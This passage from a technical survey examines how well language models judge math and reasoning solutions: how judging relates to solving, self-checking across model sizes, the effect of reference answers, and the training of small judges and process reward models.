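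A judge's tendency to favour stronger solvers does less harm when the aim is to rank solvers than when it is to assess single solutions. Judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose the better solver's answers more often in over 90% of the pairs of models. They were less useful for improving answers. Even with the best of the four larger judges, the chosen answers were on average only 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the better solver's own. Having the judge also solve the problem and taking the most common of the three answers worked at least as well on average.

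### How closely judging follows solving

In *Variation in Verification*, the judge's balanced accuracy, averaged over all problems, rises almost linearly with its solving ability. The pattern changes when the problems are separated by difficulty.

| Problems | Average success rate of the 15 models | How balanced accuracy changes as judges get better at solving |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Rises a little in mathematics, then levels off near 65%; flat in the other two areas |
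| Medium | 40–50% | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises steadily, then steeply among judges that solve about 90% or more |

On easy problems, the best models have nearly the same solving scores but differ widely as judges, so these scores are a poor way to choose a judge among them.

The 65% plateau is not necessarily a fixed limit. "Hard" means hard for these 15 models, the strongest of which date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-5 later reached a balanced accuracy of about 90% on the Olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify. The two tests use different problems and solvers, but the result shows that a strong enough judge can do well on problems that many models get wrong.

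In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-5 judge best on the particular problems they can solve, using 800 problems from ProcessBench. Each model tried to solve the problems and, separately, looked for the first wrong step in the solutions that ProcessBench supplies. The table shows how often each model gave the right verdict.

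| Model and problems | Problems it solved | Problems it did not solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% |

These differences of 34 to 46 points may reflect the share of sound solutions rather than a dependence of judging on solving. The models correctly judged 73–97% of the sound solutions but only 5–10% of the flawed ones, so their overall accuracy depended mostly on that share. In ProcessBench, easy problems are more likely to have sound solutions, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 are more likely to solve them. A judge that accepted every solution would therefore also score higher on the problems it could solve.

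The very low scores on flawed solutions may also come from how the researchers counted steps. In one example, GPT-4 correctly objected to a claim about the signs of sine and cosine but called it step 3, while the label was 2 because ProcessBench counts from zero. If the models often counted from one, many correct findings would have been marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is strict and that shared difficulty may explain part of the link. A better test would compare solved and unsolved problems of similar difficulty, with TPR and TNR measured separately.

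Training experiments give clearer evidence because they change one ability and measure the other. The table shows results from *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, described earlier, which trained copies of the same Qwen2.5 models either to solve or to judge. The solving score is the average accuracy on six sets of problems, and the judging score is the accuracy of verdicts on solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

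| Size | Judging before training | After training to solve: solving / judging | After training to judge: solving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 20.2% / 46.0% | 21.7% / 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 28.5% / 55.2% | 29.5% / 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 38.9% / 68.8% | 38.4% / 69.5% |

The two 1.5-billion-parameter models solve problems about equally well, but one scores 16 points higher at judging. It also judges better than the 3-billion-parameter model trained to solve, even though that model is the better solver. Solving ability therefore does not determine judging ability, at least in very small models. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result.

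Among larger models without special training, a better solver can also be a worse judge. In the experiment by Stephan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B was the best solver, but Qwen2.5-14B judged better on all three sets of problems, by 3 to 4 points. None of these studies tests whether size has any effect of its own, which would require comparing models of different sizes that solve problems equally well and have had the same kind of training.

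### When a 7-billion-parameter judge matches GPT-4o

A small judge can be almost as useful as a much larger one, but mostly where neither helps much. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o to filter solutions from three solvers, and measured how much the share of correct solutions rose on each problem. The two judges gave similar improvements in three situations:

- On easy problems, both accepted nearly all the correct solutions, and there were few wrong ones to remove.
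- On very hard problems, neither could distinguish right from wrong well.
- With a strong solver, both missed most of the errors.

The improvement was at most about 10 percentage points in each of these situations. GPT-4o had its largest advantage on medium-difficulty problems with weak or medium solvers, because these solvers make many errors that a good judge can catch. A user who finds that a small judge matches a large one should therefore check whether either improves on the solver alone.

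Filtering can also reduce the need for a large solver. On mathematics problems that models solved 70–80% of the time, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference fell to 2.5 points. The smaller solver gained more because it made more mistakes and GPT-4o caught a larger share of them.

### Judging similar models

A judge may also miss errors because it reasons like the solver. *Beyond Solving* (Lu et al., ICLR 2026) tested 37 models on nine tasks in mathematics, logic, common sense and factual knowledge. Its main analysis compares how 21 models judge their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families.

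As reported earlier, larger judges were more accurate but did not accept fewer wrong solutions. Comparing model families helps explain this. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, somewhat larger within a family and largest across families.

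The researchers measured similarity directly by turning each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists from different models. Judges accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's, both within and across model families. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

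Judges may do better on other model families partly because the solvers differ in strength. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong solver, whose errors are few and hard to catch. When it judges other families, it sees a mix of strong and weak solvers, and Zhou and colleagues found that weak solvers' errors are easier to catch. Lu and colleagues average over these solvers, so their comparison does not separate the effect of similarity between judge and solver from the effect of solver strength. The judges in *Verification Mirage* all saw the same wrong answers and still favoured their own, so similarity probably has some effect apart from solver strength.

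The family labels are also imprecise. The "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own larger model, so a Qwen judge and a DeepSeek solver may have much in common. The similarity of the models' solutions is a better guide to choosing a judge than the name of the developer.

### Whether stronger models check their own work better

Studies appear to disagree about whether stronger models are better at checking their own work, in large part because the studies measure success differently.

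*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the generation-verification gap, which is essentially verifier gain calculated for each problem and then averaged.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, for Qwen2 models on grade-school mathematics. The judges wrote out their reasoning and scored each solution, and the researchers kept those with high scores.

| Solver | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
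|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
| 1.5B | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

A larger judge nearly always helps a given solver more, but the benefit from a given judge mostly shrinks as the solver grows. The smallest judge made the two largest solvers less accurate. When a model checks its own work, the judge and solver grow together, so the two effects partly cancel. The gaps for self-checking are 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points, with no steady trend above the smallest size.

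Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that self-checking improves with scale, because they also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement in accuracy by the solver's original error rate. If a solver's accuracy on a problem rises from 50% to 55%, the gap is 5 points and the relative gap is 10%. If it rises from 90% to 92%, the gap is 2 points but the relative gap is 20%. With some ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in training, but the ordinary gap did not.

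Lu and colleagues found that newer, stronger models gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions. They measured the ordinary gain. Their main analysis used models with extra training after the initial stage of learning from text, while Song and colleagues used models without it. Extra training may teach a model to check its work as it solves. If it has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, a second check will find few more. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that the checks worked.

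A comparison of Qwen models before and after the extra training supports the same conclusion. The training made Qwen3 models 35 points more accurate as solvers on average, but they accepted a larger share of their own wrong solutions and gained less from judging their own work. Some of the drop in gain is unavoidable because a more accurate solver makes fewer errors that judging could remove, but this does not explain why the models accepted a larger share of those errors. The same training made the models better at judging solutions from other model families.

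*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) measures how far self-checking falls short of perfect selection. Two commercial models each wrote eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems, then chose the one they trusted most. GPT-5.4-mini found a correct answer at least once on 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one on only 41.9%. Jain reports that self-checking achieved 36% of the improvement perfect selection would have brought, which implies that a single attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. Self-checking therefore gained about 7 points over a single attempt, which is what Song and colleagues measure, and fell about 13 points short of perfect selection, which is what Jain measures. The gain and the shortfall can both grow as models improve, so Jain's finding that the stronger model has the larger shortfall, which rests on only two models, does not contradict Song and colleagues.

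In Jain's experiment, an outside judge helped only if it was at least as capable as the solver. Compared with self-selection, a stronger judge raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These differences amount to three problems and two problems, too few to be convincing alone, but they match the table from Song and colleagues. In that table, the 7-billion-parameter solver gained more from the 72-billion-parameter judge than from judging its own answers, while the largest solver gained more from judging its own answers than from any smaller judge.

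Very small models often can't improve their own work. Song and colleagues found that almost no self-checking method helped Qwen models of 0.5 billion parameters or Llama-2-7B. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model often changed correct solutions into wrong ones when revising, while models with 12 billion or more parameters made better use of feedback. A 4-billion-parameter model could teach itself to solve logic puzzles about who is lying when they involved two or three people, but not when they involved six to eight. The threshold varies, since other researchers have reported self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters.

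Small models can fail at checking even when the check is simple. Song and colleagues tested self-checking on four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Among the Qwen2 models, it helped only the one with 72 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from 9% to 26%. The smaller models solved at most 2% of the puzzles and did not improve. The researchers suggest this is because models see many checked mathematics solutions during training but few checked sudokus. This would fit the earlier experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles after training on that task. A small model may therefore need relevant training before it can carry out even a simple check.

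## What changes when the judge is given the right answer

A judge with a reference answer mostly doesn't need to solve the problem. It only has to find the final answer in the solution and decide whether that answer means the same as the reference.

Giving the judge the right answer should shrink the advantage of size. Suppose again that judges without a reference accept only solutions that match their own answers, and that two wrong answers match a fifth of the time. A small judge that solves 40% of the problems then has a balanced accuracy of 64%, and a large one that solves 90% has 94%. With a reference, the judge only has to compare two answers. If the small judge compares correctly 95% of the time and the large one 98%, the gap falls from 30 points to 3. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the narrowing to look for in the experiments.

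A judge given the right answer must still find the final answer in the solution, which may be long, and recognize it when it is written differently, such as "one hundred" where the reference has 100. Simple programs that look for a set phrase often fail at this. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked models to end with "Final answer:" and used a program to find and check what followed. The program understated Llama-3-70B's accuracy on mathematics by 30 points, almost entirely because the model had not followed the format.

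### Sixteen small judges with the answer in hand

SLMJury is the largest test of small judges that have a reference. Laddha and colleagues had two solvers, Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, answer 32,412 questions from eight datasets:

- mathematics: GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH
- school science: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge
- general reasoning: HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (avoiding popular misconceptions)

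Sixteen judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then assessed the 64,824 solutions. They always received the reference answer and, for mathematics, also a worked solution if the dataset had one. A program extracted the final answer from each solution and compared it with the reference answer, and a judge's verdict counted as right if it agreed with the program's result.

Most judges did this twice, once with a ten-token limit, enough for a one-word verdict, and once with an 8,192-token limit, which let them reason first. Three Phi-4 models always reason, so they did it only with the longer limit. The last row of the table is calculated from the solvers' accuracy.

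| Judge | Parameters | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.55% | 87.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 89.51% | 87.93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 88.96% | 87.43% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | – | 88.75% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14B | – | 88.24% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.22% | 87.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 86.79% | 83.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 77.45% | 86.62% |
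| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 3.8B | – | 83.32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 79.76% | 81.77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 73.92% | 79.91% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3B | 77.65% | 76.89% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 43.15% | 65.53% |
| *Accepting everything* | – | 68.4% | 68.4% |

Above about 4 billion parameters, size makes little difference. Phi-4-mini scores within 1.4 points of Phi-4, which is almost four times as large. With each Qwen3 model at its better setting, going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters adds 9.6 points, while going from 4 to 14 billion adds 1.7.

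The wording of the prompt can matter more than that. Telling Qwen3-4B to act as a logic-focused evaluator raised its score on quick verdicts from 87.56% to 89.74%, slightly above Phi-4's standard score. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to grade leniently cut its quick-verdict score to 76.59%, and asking Phi-4-mini to be strict cut its reasoned-verdict score to 75.70%. Qwen3-14B's quick-verdict score varied by only 0.08 points across the six roles tested.

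The solver's strength also mattered less when judges had a reference answer. Qwen3-14B's accuracy as a judge differed by less than a point between the two solvers. But in Zhou and colleagues' experiments without references, judges missed many more of the errors made by strong solvers than of those made by weaker ones.

### Quick verdicts and reasoned ones

Thirteen judges worked under both the 10-token and the 8,192-token limits. Eight did better on mathematics with 10 tokens, and eight did better on general reasoning with 8,192 tokens, when they reasoned before judging. The table shows accuracy for four of the judges, first with 10 tokens and then with 8,192.

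| Judge | GSM-Plus | MATH | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 97.0 → 90.3 | 92.1 → 91.9 | 79.5 → 79.2 | 93.9 → 92.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7 → 91.6 | 93.8 → 92.7 | 76.6 → 79.4 | 71.4 → 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2 → 94.5 | 93.1 → 90.9 | 55.4 → 75.7 | 64.4 → 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.4 → 89.7 | 91.1 → 89.4 | 76.0 → 73.8 | 91.6 → 75.5 |

Laddha and colleagues suggest that the mathematics results arise because matching a number leaves little for reasoning to improve, and because a judge that reasons may follow the solver's argument and accept its conclusion. They think reasoning helps with general questions because tasks such as resolving a pronoun take several steps. This explanation is less convincing, because the judge already has the correct option and doesn't need to resolve the pronoun. The judge may instead struggle to identify which option the solver's reasoning settles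 on, and writing this out could help. Qwen2.5-7B's quick verdicts on HellaSwag were less accurate than accepting every solution, which would score 61%.

The effect also varies by judge. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with reasoning on all four of these datasets, and Phi-4 didn't improve on any of them. The prompts differed, and the Qwen3 models switched from always choosing the most likely token to sampling at random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of reasoning.

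Laddha and colleagues estimate that quick verdicts cost nearly 800 times less than reasoned ones, but their estimate ignores the cost of reading the solution. If a judge reads 500 tokens, and each token it writes costs four times as much as one it reads, a ten-token verdict is about 60 times cheaper than one that reaches the 8,192-token limit. Most reasoned verdicts probably stop well before the limit, which would reduce the saving further.

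### What a score of 89.55% means

Laddha and colleagues conclude that small models are capable judges across domains, but some of the scores are close to or below what a judge would get by accepting every solution. On GSM8K, the solvers were right 95.45% and 82.49% of the time, so this baseline is 89%, and Qwen3-0.6B's quick verdicts scored 89.2%. Across all eight datasets the baseline is about 68%, which Llama-3.2-1B failed to reach under either limit. Phi-4 beat the baseline by 21 points, so its score is not just the result of accepting most solutions.

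The paper does not list TPR and TNR, but an appendix gives enough data to estimate them. When the three best judges gave quick verdicts, 60–65% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. If that range holds for Phi-4, it rejected about 79% of the wrong solutions and accepted about 94% of the right ones. That would make it a useful filter, since keeping only the solutions it accepted would raise the share of correct ones from 68% to about 91%.

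Some of those apparent mistakes are probably errors in the labels. On HellaSwag, six judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79% and 80% when they reasoned first. Such close agreement is odd for a task that only requires comparing two options, but it would make sense if the program had misread many of the solvers' answers. ARC-Easy scores had a similar ceiling of about 88%, with Qwen3-14B at 87.9%. The same model scored 98.9% in the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who used different solvers and took their labels from a large model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

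In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a decision-only judge led GPT-6 by 0.8 points on 240 answers but trailed it by 2.5 points after people corrected faulty labels.

SLMJury's prompts and labels concern only the final answer, so it does not test whether judges can find faulty steps. Its results support only the claim that small models of about 4 billion parameters or more are good at checking a final answer against a known one.

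### Why the best judge of correctness falls to ninth

Laddha and colleagues also had the judges give scores from 1 to 5 without a reference answer. They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. On summaries of news articles, Phi-4 agreed best with human annotators, with a correlation of 0.52. On 80 conversations from MT-Bench, where two much larger models provided the scores for comparison, Phi-4-Reasoning came first with 0.57, while Phi-4 came ninth with 0.21, behind Qwen3-1.7B.

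The researchers suggest that judging correctness mainly requires matching an answer, while scoring a conversation requires an overall view of its quality, which reasoning helps to form. This fits the MT-Bench results, where the top seven judges all have a reasoning mode. But Phi-4 beat both of its larger reasoning siblings on the summaries, so reasoning does not always help with open-ended scoring. A judge of summaries can check them against the source article, but a judge of conversations has no comparable text, so Phi-4 may be best when it has a text to check against. The exact rank of ninth means little with only 80 conversations, but the difference between 0.21 and 0.57 is probably too large to be chance.

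### The same judges with and without a reference

The results of JudgeBoard and SLMJury conflict much less once we account for whether the judge saw a reference answer. In JudgeBoard, Llama-3.1-8B judged 52% of the algebra answers correctly, 2 points better than accepting every answer. In SLMJury, its quick verdicts on MATH were 91% accurate, 28 points better than accepting every answer. The solvers and questions also differ, so a cleaner test gives the same judge the same solutions with and without a reference.

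*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* tests judges with and without the reference answer on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest MATH problems. It measures their agreement with a rule-based checker on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Qwen3-1.7B, about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with the reference answer, so on this task having the answer improved agreement far more than the extra parameters did.

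*VerifyBench* (2025) reports a different pattern for older models.

| Judge | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.4% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout (17B active) | 74.0% | 90.0% |

Every judge improved with a reference answer, but the smallest improved least, and the difference between the 3- and 70-billion-parameter models grew from about 20 points to 22. A reference therefore does not always cancel the advantage of size. The most likely explanation is that a judge must compare answers well enough to make full use of the reference, and that beyond this threshold more parameters add little. Reaching the threshold depends on the model as well as its size. Phi-4-mini, for example, is only slightly larger than Llama-3.2-3B but scored 6 points higher in SLMJury.

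### Expert references and wrong ones

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder use of a reference than matching a number, which is the easiest. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked each response. A response counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong, so the labels cover more than the final answer. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

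Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The table shows each judge's agreement with the annotators, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It separates the questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had not.

| Judge | Answered correctly: none / own / human | Answered wrongly: none / own / human |
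|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.69 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 / 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.65 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.21 / 0.56 |

On questions they had answered wrongly, all the judges, including GPT-4o, were close to chance without a reference. This supports the premise that judging takes much the same ability as solving. A human-written reference raised agreement sharply, and Qwen2.5-7B with one did better than GPT-4o without one. But GPT-4o led Qwen2.5-7B by 0.25 when both had human-written references, up from 0.08 when neither had a reference. The exact differences are uncertain because the margins of error are around 0.1 and each judge answered a different set of questions wrongly.

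A reference helps only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues introduced errors into some references while keeping their style, and tested all five judges on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Average agreement was 0.69 with the correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. A reference taken at random from another question did no measurable harm (0.50). The wrong references mostly led judges to reject correct responses, though judges occasionally detected the error and did not follow the reference.

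Wrong references are not rare. Of the 40 MT-Bench questions, 15 came with a GPT-4 reference that had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Writing and checking each finance question and its answer took about an hour. Having a model write the reference and a person check it takes less work. With GPT-4o references that people had confirmed as correct, agreement was 0.61.

### Small models trained to match answers

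If comparing answers is a narrow skill, a very small model should be able to learn it. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 43,000 examples, each with a question, a response, a reference answer and a label. They varied the wording and notation of many answers to teach the models to recognise equivalent forms. In the table below, "unseen" datasets are those that did not appear in training.

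| Matcher | Test set | Unseen datasets | Unseen mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5B | 96.9% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| xVerify, 3B | 97.3% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| xVerify, 32B | 97.4% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 96.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |

A 64-fold increase in size adds about one point on unseen datasets and nearly four on unseen mathematics, where equivalent answers can be written in very different ways. The right kind of training matters more than size. JudgeLM-33B, an older model trained to score responses in general, reached only 52% on the test set. Chen and colleagues also tested six rule-based programs, and none exceeded 80%.

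Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a still smaller judge, a 210-million-parameter encoder, on about a million examples labelled by a large model. An encoder classifies a text without writing anything, so it is a kind of decision-only judge. On MATH, it agreed with the large model's labels 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.6% for Qwen3-14B and 58.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, neither of which had special training. Training raised Qwen3-0.6B to 90.5%. The encoder takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. Even a 14-billion-parameter judge can therefore be larger than necessary for checking final answers.

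### When there is no usable reference

References are most practical for benchmarks and training, where an hour spent preparing one reference answer can help judge thousands of solutions. A judge checking a solver's answer to a new question has no reference, because anyone who had one would not need the solver. Small judges therefore lack their best source of help in many settings where people would want to use them.

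A reference can also be incomplete. If a question has several right answers and the reference gives only one, a judge that looks for a match will reject the others. The causal questions that Vaidya and colleagues used have this problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* recommends matching only for questions specific enough to have a single answer, apart from differences in wording. Where a question has more than one correct solution, it suggests listing several.

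Proofs are harder to judge with a reference because the argument is itself the answer. An official proof shows one approach, and when a solver takes another, the judge has to check whether each step is valid, much as it would without a reference.

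## Training small judges and letting them reason longer

Developers can improve a small judge that has no reference answer by training it on examples of judging, or by letting it write more before it gives a verdict. The two methods overlap, because some of the most successful training teaches judges to write much longer critiques. With either method, a judge with 7 to 14 billion parameters can find errors in mathematics better than an ordinary prompted model with 72 billion.

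### Training on labelled steps

A process reward model gives each step a probability r of being correct. As Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, set out, the probability that the first error is at step j is then

P(first error at step j) = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_(j−1) × (1 − r_j)

If a model gives the four steps of the cosine solution probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 of being correct, the probability that step 3 is the first error is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. The probability that there is no error is about 0.10. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the outcome that matches the label.

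The labels can come from people or from a calculation. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems. Each label is 1, 0 or −1. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) read 1 as correct and useful, 0 as correct but not the best way forward, and −1 as wrong. Zheng and colleagues counted both 1 and 0 as correct when they trained their own judge.

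Math-Shepherd trained another process reward model without human labels. It had a model continue a solution several times from each step, and labelled the step by how often the continuations reached the known final answer. If 10 of 16 continuations from step 2 of the cosine solution reached 152 and none did from step 3, the labels would correctly locate the error at step 3.

The table shows balanced F1 on ProcessBench.

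| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, prompted | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B, estimated labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Training on human labels put the 7-billion-parameter model 11 points ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model in the same family. This slightly overstates the smaller model's advantage, because the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B scored higher, at 61.2. The comparison with Math-Shepherd is also imperfect, because that judge started from Mistral-7B, an older model with no special training in mathematics.

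Two judges that start from similar models and score about the same on easy problems can still differ greatly on hard ones because of their training. Skywork-PRM-7B also started from a Qwen2.5-Math model, and it scored slightly higher than the PRM800K judge on GSM8K (70.8) but only 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Choosing the best cutoff for Omni-MATH raised that score only to 23.1.

### Why estimated labels fail on hard problems

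Estimated labels measure whether a solver is likely to reach the right answer from a given step, not whether the step is valid. The two usually agree on easy problems, but on hard ones some valid steps are labeled incorrect and some invalid steps are labeled correct.

A sound step can get a bad label because the solver fails to finish the problem. If a solver succeeds from a sound step only 5% of the time, all 16 continuations will fail 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶), and the step will get the same label as a fatal mistake. Zheng and colleagues point out that a false step can also get a good label, because solvers often reach right answers to hard problems through faulty reasoning. Some solvers can recover from a step that others cannot, so the labels also depend on which model writes the continuations, as Zheng and colleagues note.

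Developers can remove many of the bad labels by checking them against a second source. Pala and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model assess steps that already had estimated labels, and kept only the steps where the model agreed with the label. Adding 55,000 of these examples to 345,000 from PRM800K raised their 7-billion-parameter judge's ProcessBench score from 65.2 to 69.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose developers used about 1.5 million automatic labels, scored 73.5. Estimated labels therefore cause problems mainly when developers don't filter them.

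Pala and colleagues also made the judge work in two stages. It first decides whether a step contains a mathematical error or contradicts something earlier, then uses those two findings to score the step. On PRMBench, using two stages added 2.8 points, while separating the two types of error added only 0.4. Even the version trained on PRM800K alone combined human labels with error types supplied by the 32-billion-parameter model.

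A judge that is better at finding errors is not necessarily better at choosing solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight solutions to each problem in three math datasets, then had various judges pick one.

| Judge | ProcessBench | Accuracy of chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 31.5 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 60.6% |
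| A perfect judge | – | 69.1% |

The judge with the highest ProcessBench score was almost no better at this than the one with the lowest. This may be partly because Math-Shepherd learned to predict right answers, which this test rewards. The solver was also strong for its size, and strong solvers' errors are harder to catch.

### Training without any labels

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model with neither human labels nor known answers. They started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used its own probabilities as the source of training signal:

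1. Take a solution and a guess about where its first error is.
2. Write a plus sign after each step before that point and a minus sign after the suspected error.
3. Measure how probable the model finds those signs.
4. Do this for about 13 solutions in one long text, so that the earlier solutions and their signs serve as examples for the later ones.
5. Train a copy of the model to propose error positions that make the signs as probable as possible.

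The baseline was the same 14-billion-parameter model without the extra training, scoring each solution separately. Balanced F1 rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on GSM8K and from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. The average over all four sets rose from 37 to 48.

This is still slightly below the 50.5 that Zheng and colleagues got by asking the same model to write one critique of each solution. The unsupervised judge is faster, though, because it scores the steps as it reads them and writes nothing. When choosing among eight solutions, it scored 60.1%, matching the 60.0% of a judge that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on the PRM800K human labels, but nearly every other judge in that test matched the trained judge too.

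### Judges that report their own reliability

Estimated labels are noisy as well as biased. If a solver succeeds from some step exactly half the time, 16 continuations will produce from 5 to 11 successes in 92% of cases. Standard training treats the observed success rate as the true one.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, instead trained a judge called BetaPRM to predict two numbers for each step: the chance of success, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the prediction is more reliable. The uncertainty of the prediction is

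σ = √[μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)]

Two steps can both have a μ of 0.8, but the uncertainty is 0.18 if κ is 4 and 0.04 if κ is 99. A standard process reward model would give both steps the same score.

The researchers trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on problems that combine text and images. When choosing among 16 solutions, BetaPRM was on average 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than a standard process reward model, depending on the starting model. The two were about equally good at detecting wrong steps. BetaPRM was most useful in practice for deciding when to stop generating solutions. Stopping once one solution was reliably ahead, and otherwise restarting from doubtful steps, used 17 to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions and was slightly more accurate.

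A high κ means that the judge's estimate of how often a solver would succeed from that point is reliable. BetaPRM can still assign a high κ to a false step if that step tends to lead to the right answer.

### Training judges to write critiques

A process reward model gives scores but no reasons. Developers can also train a judge to write critiques, either by having it imitate good examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own critiques and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward.

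*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tried both training and longer reasoning on two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The second had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. Each model first learned to imitate about 10,000 critiques that had reached the right verdict, all written by a 32-billion-parameter model.

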